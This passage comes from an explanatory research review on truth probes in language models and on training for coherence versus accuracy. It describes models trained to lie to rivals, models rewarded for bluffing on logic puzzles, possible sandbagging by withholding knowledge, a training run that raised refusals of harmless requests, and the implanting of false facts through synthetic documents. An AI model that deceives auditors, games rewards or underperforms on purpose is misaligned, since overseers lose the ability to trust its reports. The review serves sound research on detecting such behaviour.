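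Most of this knowledge was already in the output. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, because valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones. But all 1,200 margins were above zero, so the answer was always YES. The researchers fitted a new threshold of about 2.93, so that an invalid conclusion with a margin of 2 gets a NO, while a valid one with a margin of 4 still gets a YES. This raised accuracy to 81% on types of proof not used to fit the threshold. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the margins towards zero.

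Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose answers are uninformative:

| Margin | Probe | Diagnosis | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well | Ranks well | Badly calibrated readout | A new threshold |
| Near chance | Ranks well | Knowledge that the output conceals | Internal access |
| Near chance | Near chance | No verdict found | Neither |

Here, "conceals" means only that the output doesn't express a verdict that the activations contain. It doesn't imply intent. The models concealed little on these logic problems, and the larger ones concealed less. The probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion.

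A new threshold can't fix every failure. When the 4-billion-parameter version of the model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words, the margin's AUROC fell as low as 0.03, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. An auditor who relies on margins should therefore check them on questions with known answers, in the same format as the audit questions.

A bad threshold can't explain the TruthfulQA results either, because P(True) was at best slightly better than chance there at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Under this scheme, TruthfulQA would count as a case of concealed knowledge, unless the probe was only detecting misconceptions.

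The logic probes could use a similar shortcut. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 when they were present, so it could detect many invalid conclusions without checking the logic. The researchers avoided this in a second task, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge a claim about its final position. Each false position was the correct answer to another problem, so the claim alone did not reveal whether it was true. On paths of four to six steps, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so neither found much signal. The probe added more on paths of two or three steps, which the model could partly solve. There the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

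When a model writes freely, a probe should also be compared with features of the visible text. When the models wrote their own conclusions, wrong answers tended to be fragments, so an auditor could often have detected the errors from the text, without activations or output probabilities. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten text features such as length and completeness scored 0.947 under strict marking, while a probe scored 0.818. All these experiments used synthetic English problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

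### Truth or the model's opinion of its answer

Even a probe that beats the output methods may track something other than truth, such as the model's own judgement of whether its answer is correct. That judgement usually agrees with the facts, so a probe trained to separate correct answers from incorrect ones could learn to track either.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's own judgement of it by looking at cases where they conflict. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question, about either mathematics or film actors, eight times. Lu took one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, recorded the activation at the end of each answer, and then asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. A probe that detects correctness should score correct answers that the model rejects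 higher than wrong answers that it endorses.

Lu trained directions on correctness labels in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight tests, the directions tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that reversed ranking. Lu then estimated separate directions for self-judgement and correctness. On cases in the other subject where the model's judgement conflicted with the correct answer, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's opinion with scores of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 every time. The difference between the two directions remained after adjusting for the answers' probability and length.

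This is a serious fault for someone who wants to catch errors. It is less clearly a fault in a measure of belief, because a correct answer that the model rejects may be a lucky guess. But a probe that tracks the model's opinion mostly provides the same information as a follow-up question. The test used only questions that a model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and only answers on which it gave a confident opinion, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

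### Knowledge that other models share

A probe may also succeed by recognising difficult questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training two probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One used that model's own activations at the end of the question, and the other used a different model's activations. If both probes do equally well, the signal is not private to the model being audited.

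Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than another model's activations did. There may be no private signal, or the models may be too similar for the test to reveal one. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe could predict one model's success fairly well from signs of the other's.

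Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They did not retrain the probes on this subset, because a probe could then succeed by predicting the opposite of the other model's result. A small advantage now appeared for factual questions, closing roughly 5% of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect score. It was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's own recall of facts. There was no advantage in mathematics.

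The factual advantage also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, though less consistently across datasets. These results are about predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly, not judging whether a given statement is true. An auditor who can't see a closed model's activations might make these predictions nearly as well with an open model, given enough of the closed model's answers marked right or wrong.

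### Recall

Some errors come from strong associations rather than missing knowledge. For example, a model may have learned to link Barack Obama closely with Chicago. This link helps it complete a sentence about where he studied but can also lead it to name Chicago as his birthplace. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that probes respond to this kind of recall whether or not the result is true.

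To sort the errors, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. They trained separate detectors to distinguish each type of error from correct answers.

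| Detector, LLaMA-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes did somewhat better than the output probability on associated errors, but not well enough to trust. Poor transfer can't explain this, because the training data included the same type of error. Associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular, with popularity measured by visits to a subject's Wikipedia page. A probe would therefore be less reliable on well-known people and places, where an auditor might expect it to work best.

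### Likelihood, instructions and familiarity

True statements are often more probable than false ones, and truthful answers usually follow instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests that reverse such relationships. In the first, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong next answer more probable than the right one. The second uses a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but is not instructed to state it. The third asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then offers "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

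All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. This suggests that better training data can remove some confounds, though only those that researchers have thought to test for.

The paper also includes role-play data from three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Normally, the truthful answers would follow a neutral instruction and the false answers would follow a role-play instruction, such as to be a flat-earther, so a probe could tell them apart just by recognising the instruction. von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a version in which both answers follow the role-play instruction. Many of the probes failed on the role-play data, especially on this version.

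*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example of a probe that tracks the expected answer. Gemma-2-9B was trained with rewards to report a secret value in the prompt, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. It gave the false value on every rival trial tested. The true value and the expected answer are identical on ally trials, so a probe trained only on those trials could learn either one. That probe scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

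The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating truth from the expected answer. Because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may be reading a stored copy of it rather than a judgement about truth.

Jayabahu also found a problem with retraining a probe in each new setting. For one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a retrained probe and a fixed one were both perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one scored 0.986. Retraining on control statements to check whether a truth direction has moved is therefore safe only if the true answer differs from the expected one for some of the controls.

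Familiar wording is another confound. In Haller and colleagues' rewording tests, the model's own judgements worsened faster than the probes, so a probe may keep more of the signal than asking the model does when the wording is unfamiliar. But the probes also worsened on exam questions that the model had answered correctly before rewording, so a weak probe reading on unfamiliar wording doesn't imply that the model lacks the knowledge.

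### What does a mismatch mean?

Villuri and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-4B show how often a probe is right when it disagrees with the model. The model answered 82 of the 1,200 logic questions wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those and wrong on 30. The probe's overall accuracy was 95%, which implies 60 errors, so the other 30 must have been on questions that the model answered correctly.

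| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 1,088 | 30 |
| Model wrong | 52 | 30 |

The probe and the model's answers disagreed on 82 questions, and the model was wrong on 63% of these. Both were wrong on another 30, and comparing them cannot reveal those errors. These figures come from a balanced test on the kind of problem the probe was trained for, so the 63% could be quite different on other tests.

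An auditor without an answer key sees only what the model states and how the probe labels the statement:

| The model's answer | Probe labels the statement true | Probe labels the statement false |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | Sincere and correct, or an error that both share | A lie, a role, a bias towards "yes", or a probe error |
| "False" | Withheld knowledge, a role, a bias towards "no", or a probe error | Sincere and correct, or a truth that both reject |

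If the model calls a statement true and the probe labels it false, the auditor has good reason to check the claim, but not to conclude that the model is lying. Assuming the probe's errors were evenly split, Qwen3-0.6B would have produced about 600 such mismatches on the logic problems, mainly because of a badly set threshold. The auditor should therefore look at the margin first. If it is low compared with the margins of other statements in the same format, the output already gives the auditor reason to check the claim, and the probe adds little.

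If the margin is high, the auditor can repeat the question without the role, the instructions or the earlier conversation. A different answer would show that the context changed the model's answer, though not why. Von Klinski and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define a lie as a statement that contradicts the answer the model gives consistently when asked five times as a neutral assistant. The probe isn't essential when a neutral question works. It would be more useful if the model also gave the false answer in neutral settings, but then the auditor would have no trustworthy answer from the model to check the probe against.

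The reverse mismatch, in which the model calls a statement false and the probe labels it true, could mean that the model is withholding something it knows, for example to appear less capable in a test. The probe could also be wrong. It might give "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" a high score because Obama and Chicago are strongly associated, even if the model correctly denies the statement when asked. The auditor can test for this by keeping the two names and changing the relation between them. If the probe labels nearly every such sentence true, it is responding to the association. If it doesn't, withheld knowledge is still only one possibility, and better evidence would be the model using the information in another task.

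Agreement between a probe and the model's answers doesn't prove that the answers are sincere either. In Jayabahu's game, the probe trained on ally trials ranked the rival trials almost exactly as the model's false answers did, so comparing the two would have revealed almost none of the deception. Lu's results suggest that honest mistakes would be hard to detect for the same reason, since a probe that follows the model's opinion will tend to agree with the model when it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one.

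The table also works only if every statement is either true or false. For a claim about an invented city such as Staakess, a mismatch may mean only that the model's answer and a two-valued probe's output were different guesses. The auditor needs a question that allows "I don't know" as an answer and a probe with a third label.

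## Does training for coherence make models more truthful than training for accuracy?

When an auditor finds that a model contradicts itself, the developer can train it for accuracy, using questions with known answers, or for coherence, by rewarding answers that fit together.

There is a good case for training for coherence. It needs no answer key, so it also applies to questions nobody can grade yet. It can also spread a correction to related facts. For example, if a model learns that Charlie Chaplin lived from 1889 to 1977, training it to accept what follows from those dates should also correct its answer about his age when he died.

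A fair test would train one copy of a model for coherence and another for accuracy, with the same data and computing power, and compare their accuracy, coherence and stability. The accuracy-trained copy is an important control because correct answers don't contradict each other, so improving accuracy can by itself make a model more coherent. Each of the main experiments meets only some of these conditions.

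### Training a model on its own conclusions

Models can often detect that two statements conflict more reliably than they can identify which one is true. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) based a training method on this difference in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from it.

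The researchers supply a seed statement, or the model writes one. The model then writes other statements that follow from the seed or contradict it, and estimates the probability that each one is true. A program picks the most probable combination of truth values that respects all the implications and contradictions. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the statements marked true. For fact-checking tasks, they also train it to label the rejected statements false.

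Suppose the seed is "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model also writes "Naruhito became emperor of Japan in 2019", which contradicts the seed, and gives it 0.9. Both can't be true, so three combinations remain:

| Seed | Contradicting statement | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| False | True | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
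| False | False | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The program rejects the seed, although the model had assigned it a probability above 0.5. But if the model had assigned the statement about Naruhito a probability of only 0.5, the first row would have scored highest, with 0.30 against 0.20 for each of the others, and training would have reinforced the error.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, using a set of claims called CREAK that the model has to label true or false.

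| Training | Labelled claims supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt with examples | 4 | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the true claims | 20 | 77.2% |
| Deductive closure, from the labelled claims | 20 | 80.6% |
| Deductive closure, from the model's own statements | None for training | 83.5% |
| The same without the consistency step | None for training | 77.5% |

Coherence training produced higher accuracy than the control, but the control was weak. It learned only from the true statements among 20 claims, and its accuracy varied a lot between runs. Coherence training also uses a few labelled examples, in the prompt that estimates whether a statement is true.

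To measure coherence, the researchers used pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as that Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The untrained model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs, and the fully trained one in 19.2%. A version trained only on the model's more confident seed statements, without any implications or contradictions, did so in 20.4%, so most of the gain in coherence didn't depend on them. The comparison included no model fine-tuned on labelled claims, so it doesn't show whether accuracy training would have done as well.

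The best evidence for deductive closure training is that it helps a model apply corrections to related questions. When researchers inserted ten new facts, a model fine-tuned only on those facts could answer 0.7% of questions about their consequences, compared with 41.7% for the best version of deductive closure training. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. But the inserted facts in this benchmark are deliberately false, so the experiment also shows how well the method extends a falsehood to its consequences. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use it to produce logically consistent misinformation.

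In another approach, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) put the logical rules directly into the training loss. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, groups this approach with methods whose losses are tied to fixed sets of facts and rules. A standard loss of this type, the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy a rule.

Suppose a model is trained on the rule "if Pip is a robin, Pip is a bird", and it assigns probability 0.9 to "Pip is a robin" and 0.6 to "Pip is a bird". If the two answers are treated as independent, the rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. Raising "bird" to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09, but lowering "robin" to 0.2 cuts it to 0.08, even if Pip really is a robin. The rule doesn't determine which answer should change, so the training also needs some facts that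 it holds fixed.

### Labels chosen to fit together

The strongest results for coherence training come from a method that builds its own answer key. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it Internal Coherence Maximization. It looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable, meaning that the model can infer each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is:

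score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 to the labels of three claims, each given the other two labels. The log probabilities add up to −0.43, while those for a less predictable set of labels, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to −2.12. Labelling every claim true would also be highly predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

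The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the new set if the score improves. If the score drops, it may still keep the set, but this is less likely for larger drops and later in the search. Accepting some drops lets the search recover from a poor early choice. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

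Wen and colleagues ran a control trained for accuracy on the benchmark's correct labels. In Llama 3 models, their method matched this control on checking solutions to school mathematics problems. On common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, the two were comparable with 70 billion parameters, but the control did moderately better with 8 billion. On judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, their method beat training on labels from individual crowd workers.

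Training for coherence therefore matched training for accuracy when the labels were correct and did better when they were poor. In an experiment on guessing an author's gender from a blog post, five human annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but these were only 53.8% accurate on the training examples. Training on the model's own labels led to about 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, because the model drew on better knowledge than the annotators did.

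The method fails if the concept isn't already prominent in the model. The researchers built a set of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to know this preference, and its labels led to accuracy no better than guessing.

A larger trial used the method to train a reward model, which then scored replies during further training of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. The model was much stronger than those in the other experiments, but the test measured the assistant's overall quality, not its truthfulness or coherence.

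Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when nobody supplies the answers, the accuracy comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Wen and colleagues' score is a variant in which every label helps predict every other.

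Under this definition, more coherent answers can be compressed into fewer bits. A set of answers with a joint probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, while one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Qiu and colleagues consider a learner with some labelled examples and many unlabelled questions. It maximises its accuracy on the labels minus a penalty for answers that take many bits. They prove that the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from measuring those bits with the distribution closest to the one that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation of that distribution.

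The theorem compares penalties with one another, so it doesn't show that a coherence penalty helps more than additional correct labels. Qiu and colleagues ran no direct comparison with other penalties. The theorem's result also depends on how well the pretrained model already reflects the truth, which fits the failure with the sun poems.

### Agreement between a model's description and its behaviour

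A model can be trained for agreement without being trained for truth. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to align a model's description of its own behaviour with what it does.

In one experiment, a model learned to generate sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. The researchers then asked the model for a coin's bias and rewarded the answers that best predicted its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, the R² between the model's stated biases and its actual flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A control trained on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. The control's answers matched the ten coins' true biases slightly better, with an R² of 0.69 compared with 0.63. As in Wen and colleagues' work, training for coherence nearly matched training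 for accuracy but didn't clearly beat it.

A second experiment asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe which requests it would refuse. Pres and colleagues then trained either the description to fit the behaviour or the behaviour to fit the description. Training the description made it far more informative. When another model used it to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36%. Training the behaviour instead cut successful attacks on a set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The researchers also trained a control model whose responses were judged without reference to the description. On the test with requests written by another model, the control did slightly better than the model whose behaviour was trained to fit the description.

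The experiment exposes a problem that any coherence objective shares, although it doesn't measure factual truthfulness. Agreement between a model's descriptions and its behaviour improves when either one changes to match the other, or when the descriptions become vague. Models tended to settle on claims like "be safe", which predict very little because they fit almost any behaviour. The researchers had to add rewards and restrict the format of the descriptions to prevent this. In training for truth, the equivalent of "be safe" would be to give every claim a probability of 0.5.

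### Penalising contradictions directly

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes also penalising a model for incoherent probabilities. The penalty is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's stated probabilities, a strategy known as a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar applied the same measure to forecasts. A developer can compute the penalty from the model's answers to invented problems with known logical relations, and add it to the usual training loss. Andrews reports no training experiments and stresses that the penalty should complement other training signals, because a coherent model could hold any beliefs at all.

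Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason to think that ordinary training leaves contradictions in a model. Suppose half the documents in a corpus come from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author wrote 70% of the formal documents, and the second wrote 70% of the informal ones. The best possible predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Someone could sell the predictor a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, charging £0.70 after a formal question, then buy the ticket back for £0.30 after an informal one and keep £0.40 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove the contradiction, because the predictor already predicts the text as well as possible.

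This is a stronger argument against relying on imitation of text than against training for accuracy, because an answer key has the same answer whether a question is worded formally or informally.

Dragonevskiy's experiments come closest to a fair test. They compared two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with the same batches of data and the same amount of computation. The control was trained only on facts with known truth values. The other version was also penalized when its probabilities for a statement and its negation did not add up to one, or when its probabilities differed between a Russian yes-no version and an English true-or-false version of the same question.

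The first attempt made the model more coherent but less truthful. The typical guaranteed profit on negations was 0.003 per unit staked, against 0.331 for the control. Accuracy was 78.9% on new facts, against 86.2% for the control, and 70.4% on short chains of reasoning, against 95.0%. Two of the four runs accounted for much of the drop in accuracy. Dragonevskiy found that training could go wrong in two ways. The model either gave everything a probability of 0.5 or became very confident in answers that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts.

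A second version added what Dragonevskiy calls an anchor, which penalizes the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth values for some of the statements used in the coherence training. Each figure below for a trained model is an average of ten runs.

| Measure | Before training | Accuracy only | Accuracy, coherence and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit, negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
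| Guaranteed profit, two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Guaranteed profit, transitivity (no penalty in training) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Correct on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct on chains of reasoning | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Coherence training made models clearly more coherent than accuracy training did, even on a logical relation that the penalty didn't cover (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C). Neither method was clearly more accurate, because the difference of 1.6 percentage points on facts was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about three points.

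Even that small difference may not come from coherence, because the anchor supplied truth labels that the control didn't use. Dragonevskiy also trained a version with the anchor but without the coherence penalty. Its profit was 0.118 on negations and 0.137 across formats. The result across formats was no better than the control's, so the penalty was responsible for the improvement there. On negations, the anchor alone removed more than half of the control's profit, and adding the penalty removed nearly all of the rest. Dragonevskiy doesn't report the anchor-only version's accuracy on new facts, so the effect of coherence on truthfulness can't be separated from the effect of the extra labels.

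Accuracy training raised the share of correct facts by 28 points but made the model slightly less coherent. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes also reduced contradictions between forecasts, although the training didn't target them. The effect of accuracy training on coherence may depend on the task and on whether the model learns to give probabilities or just yes-or-no answers.

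The no-arbitrage result held up fairly well in a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, where accuracy on facts was 82.2% with coherence training and 77.6% without. It was less reliable in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where one of four runs fell to 51.3% on facts, close to guessing. Four small follow-up runs with different settings avoided the collapse. The work needs independent replication. It has had no outside peer review, and Dragonevskiy kept the criteria set before each experiment in the project's own files rather than in an external registry.

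### Why removing a contradiction can make answers worse

Hofweber and colleagues relied on Joyce's proof that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative closer to the truth. It may seem that training for coherence can't do harm, but the proof doesn't say that training will find this alternative. Take a true statement with a probability of 0.9 and its negation with 0.4. Here are three coherent ways to resolve the conflict:

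| Statement (true) | Negation (false) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 |

The first row is the original, incoherent pair. Of the three adjustments, only the smallest, in the second row, improves it. The other two resemble the failures that Dragonevskiy saw without an anchor. All three adjusted pairs have a coherence penalty of zero, so if training reaches the third or fourth row, the penalty alone won't move it to the second.

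Even the smallest adjustment that makes a model's probabilities coherent can reduce the number of correct answers. Suppose a model assigns a true statement a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Moving both to 0.4 reduces the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72, but the model now gets both wordings wrong instead of one. Dragonevskiy applied this kind of correction to the untrained model's probabilities. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

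*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to remove opportunities for arbitrage. Andrews cites the finding that more consistent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but the correlation doesn't show that improving consistency would improve accuracy, because better models may be better at both.

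### Coherent falsehood

The main objection to training for coherence is that a coherent set of beliefs can be false. Dragonevskiy's example is a flat-earther whose beliefs all fit together, so nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting on the logical relations between them. Coherence helps find scattered errors, because each one is likely to conflict with something the model gets right. Errors that follow a rule of their own may not create such conflicts.

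Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether ordinary training favours the truth over a coherent falsehood. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. In some corpora the errors were random, while in others they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. The original hypothesis was that a model learns by compressing its data, and that random errors are hard to compress because the model has to memorise each one. A coherent false rule would be as easy to compress as the correct rule, so training would not favour the truth.

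One experiment seemed to support this. Krestnikov varied the number of false rules and chose one at random for each problem. The usual test, pair accuracy, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to an incorrect one. In a model with 3.5 million parameters, pair accuracy rose from 47.0% with one false rule to 79.1% with two.

The jump came from the test, pair accuracy, which compares the correct solution with only one false solution at a time. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct, and the two false rules supply a quarter each. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each false one 0.25. Pair accuracy counts this as a success, although the model gives true and false solutions equal probability overall. With ten false rules, the correct solution would still get 0.5, but each false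 one would get only 0.05.

Krestnikov therefore introduced an aggregate share, which divides the probability of the correct solution by the total for the correct solution and every possible false one. The model that copies frequencies gets 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25), or exactly 50%, however many false rules there are. On the same trained models, the two measures gave very different results:

| False rules | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share of the correct solution |
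|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

The share falls, but this isn't good evidence that the models prefer falsehood. Small models also spread some probability over solutions they have never seen, and the measure counts more of these solutions as the number of rules grows.

Krestnikov withdrew the claim that models favour truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe. A second experiment, which paired a single false rule with longer and longer tables of numbers to memorise, failed in the same way. Compression remains a possible explanation, but neither experiment measured it.

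A smaller difference between random and coherent errors remains. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had an aggregate share of 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a coherent false rule, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. The smaller models showed no preference for truth on this corpus by the aggregate measure. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a coherent false rule.

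The models also differed when generating their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, the model trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while the one trained with a coherent false rule solved 35.5%. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions in the corpus, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. This comparison is sound because a single rule gives only one false solution to each problem.

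The correct solution kept an advantage over one type of coherent error. When a false rule altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. Errors may also be able to compete with the truth without following a single rule. When a visible digit in the problem determined which false answer appeared, the correct solution's share fell to about 43% to 45% in the larger models. But in the case where Krestnikov reports both figures, the correct solution was still more probable than the chosen false answer, so the lower share may reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false system.

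The models in these experiments were trained to predict the next word in a narrow kind of text, not for coherence, and even the largest were small by 2026 standards. The results are still relevant because coherence training starts from a pretrained model, and Qiu and colleagues' guarantee is only as good as the probabilities that model assigns. If pretraining leaves a false system about as probable as the true one, a search for mutually predictable labels could settle on either. A widely repeated falsehood might even have the advantage, since its frequency in the training text would make it more probable.

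### No comparison of internal truth values

None of these studies compared how training for coherence and training for accuracy affect internal truth representations. They measured generated answers or output probabilities. Krestnikov explicitly studies behaviour, and Dragonevskiy reads a model's probabilities from the first token of its answer.

Outputs can become more coherent without any change in what a probe would read. For instance, Villuri and colleagues' new threshold corrected many of their smallest model's answers without changing its activations. Training could produce a similar correction by changing only how the last layers turn activations into words. It could also change the truth values in earlier layers, or make the outputs consistent while the internal values still conflict. Someone who tests only the answers could not distinguish the first outcome from the third.

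Researchers have studied stability even less. Dragonevskiy's comparison of question formats covers one irrelevant change, but none of the training studies tested whether a model's truth values stay the same when there is a change in what it treats as true about places like Norminsk. A model could pass every negation and paraphrase check and still reverse a whole group of linked answers together, while remaining as coherent as before.

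## Can training change the internal truth signal itself?

Cakes usually bake at about 350°F. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of documents that give 450°F instead. The model may start to answer "450" while a probe still labels that claim false, or the probe's label may change too. The model may also set the oven to 450°F when it writes software for a smart kitchen, even if the prompt doesn't mention a temperature. Training can cause any of these changes without the others, so an auditor needs to ask the model about the temperature, read the probe, and give it a task whose result depends on the claim.

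### When only the answers change

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for claiming that the goal follows, even without a proof. To be rewarded for the opposite answer, it had to list everything that does follow, and a program had to accept the list. Before this training, the model's lists were valid 77% of the time. If the reward for either answer is 1, an honest attempt on a puzzle whose goal doesn't follow earns 0.77 on average, while falsely claiming that it does always earns 1.

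When bluffing earned clearly more reward, the model usually ended up answering such puzzles honestly at most 20% of the time. In the simpler version of the task, a linear probe fitted before the training could still detect the truth afterward, so the reward had changed the answers but left the signal usable, much as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals.

A fixed probe doesn't always perform this well as training continues. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested one on a model being trained with a coding reward. The probe was for a state described in the prompt rather than for truth. Its score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

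### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change what a model treats as true by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted the facts one at a time, each with a detailed account of a world in which it was true. Some were plausible news from after the model's training data ended, and some were false versions of earlier events. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete absorbing methane, or blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

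The researchers compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one for each fact.
- **Editing.** A method called AlphaEdit altered selected parts of the model to replace one fact with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.
- **Synthetic documents.** A language model wrote articles, textbooks and papers consistent with the false fact. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

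The researchers trained a standard truth probe on the altered model's activations for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. An implant counted as successful only if the probe labelled the false claim true and the real fact false. Prompting and synthetic documents both achieved this for most kinds of fact; the main exception was blatant falsehoods. An outdated truth direction can't explain the result, because the researchers fitted the probe after altering the model.

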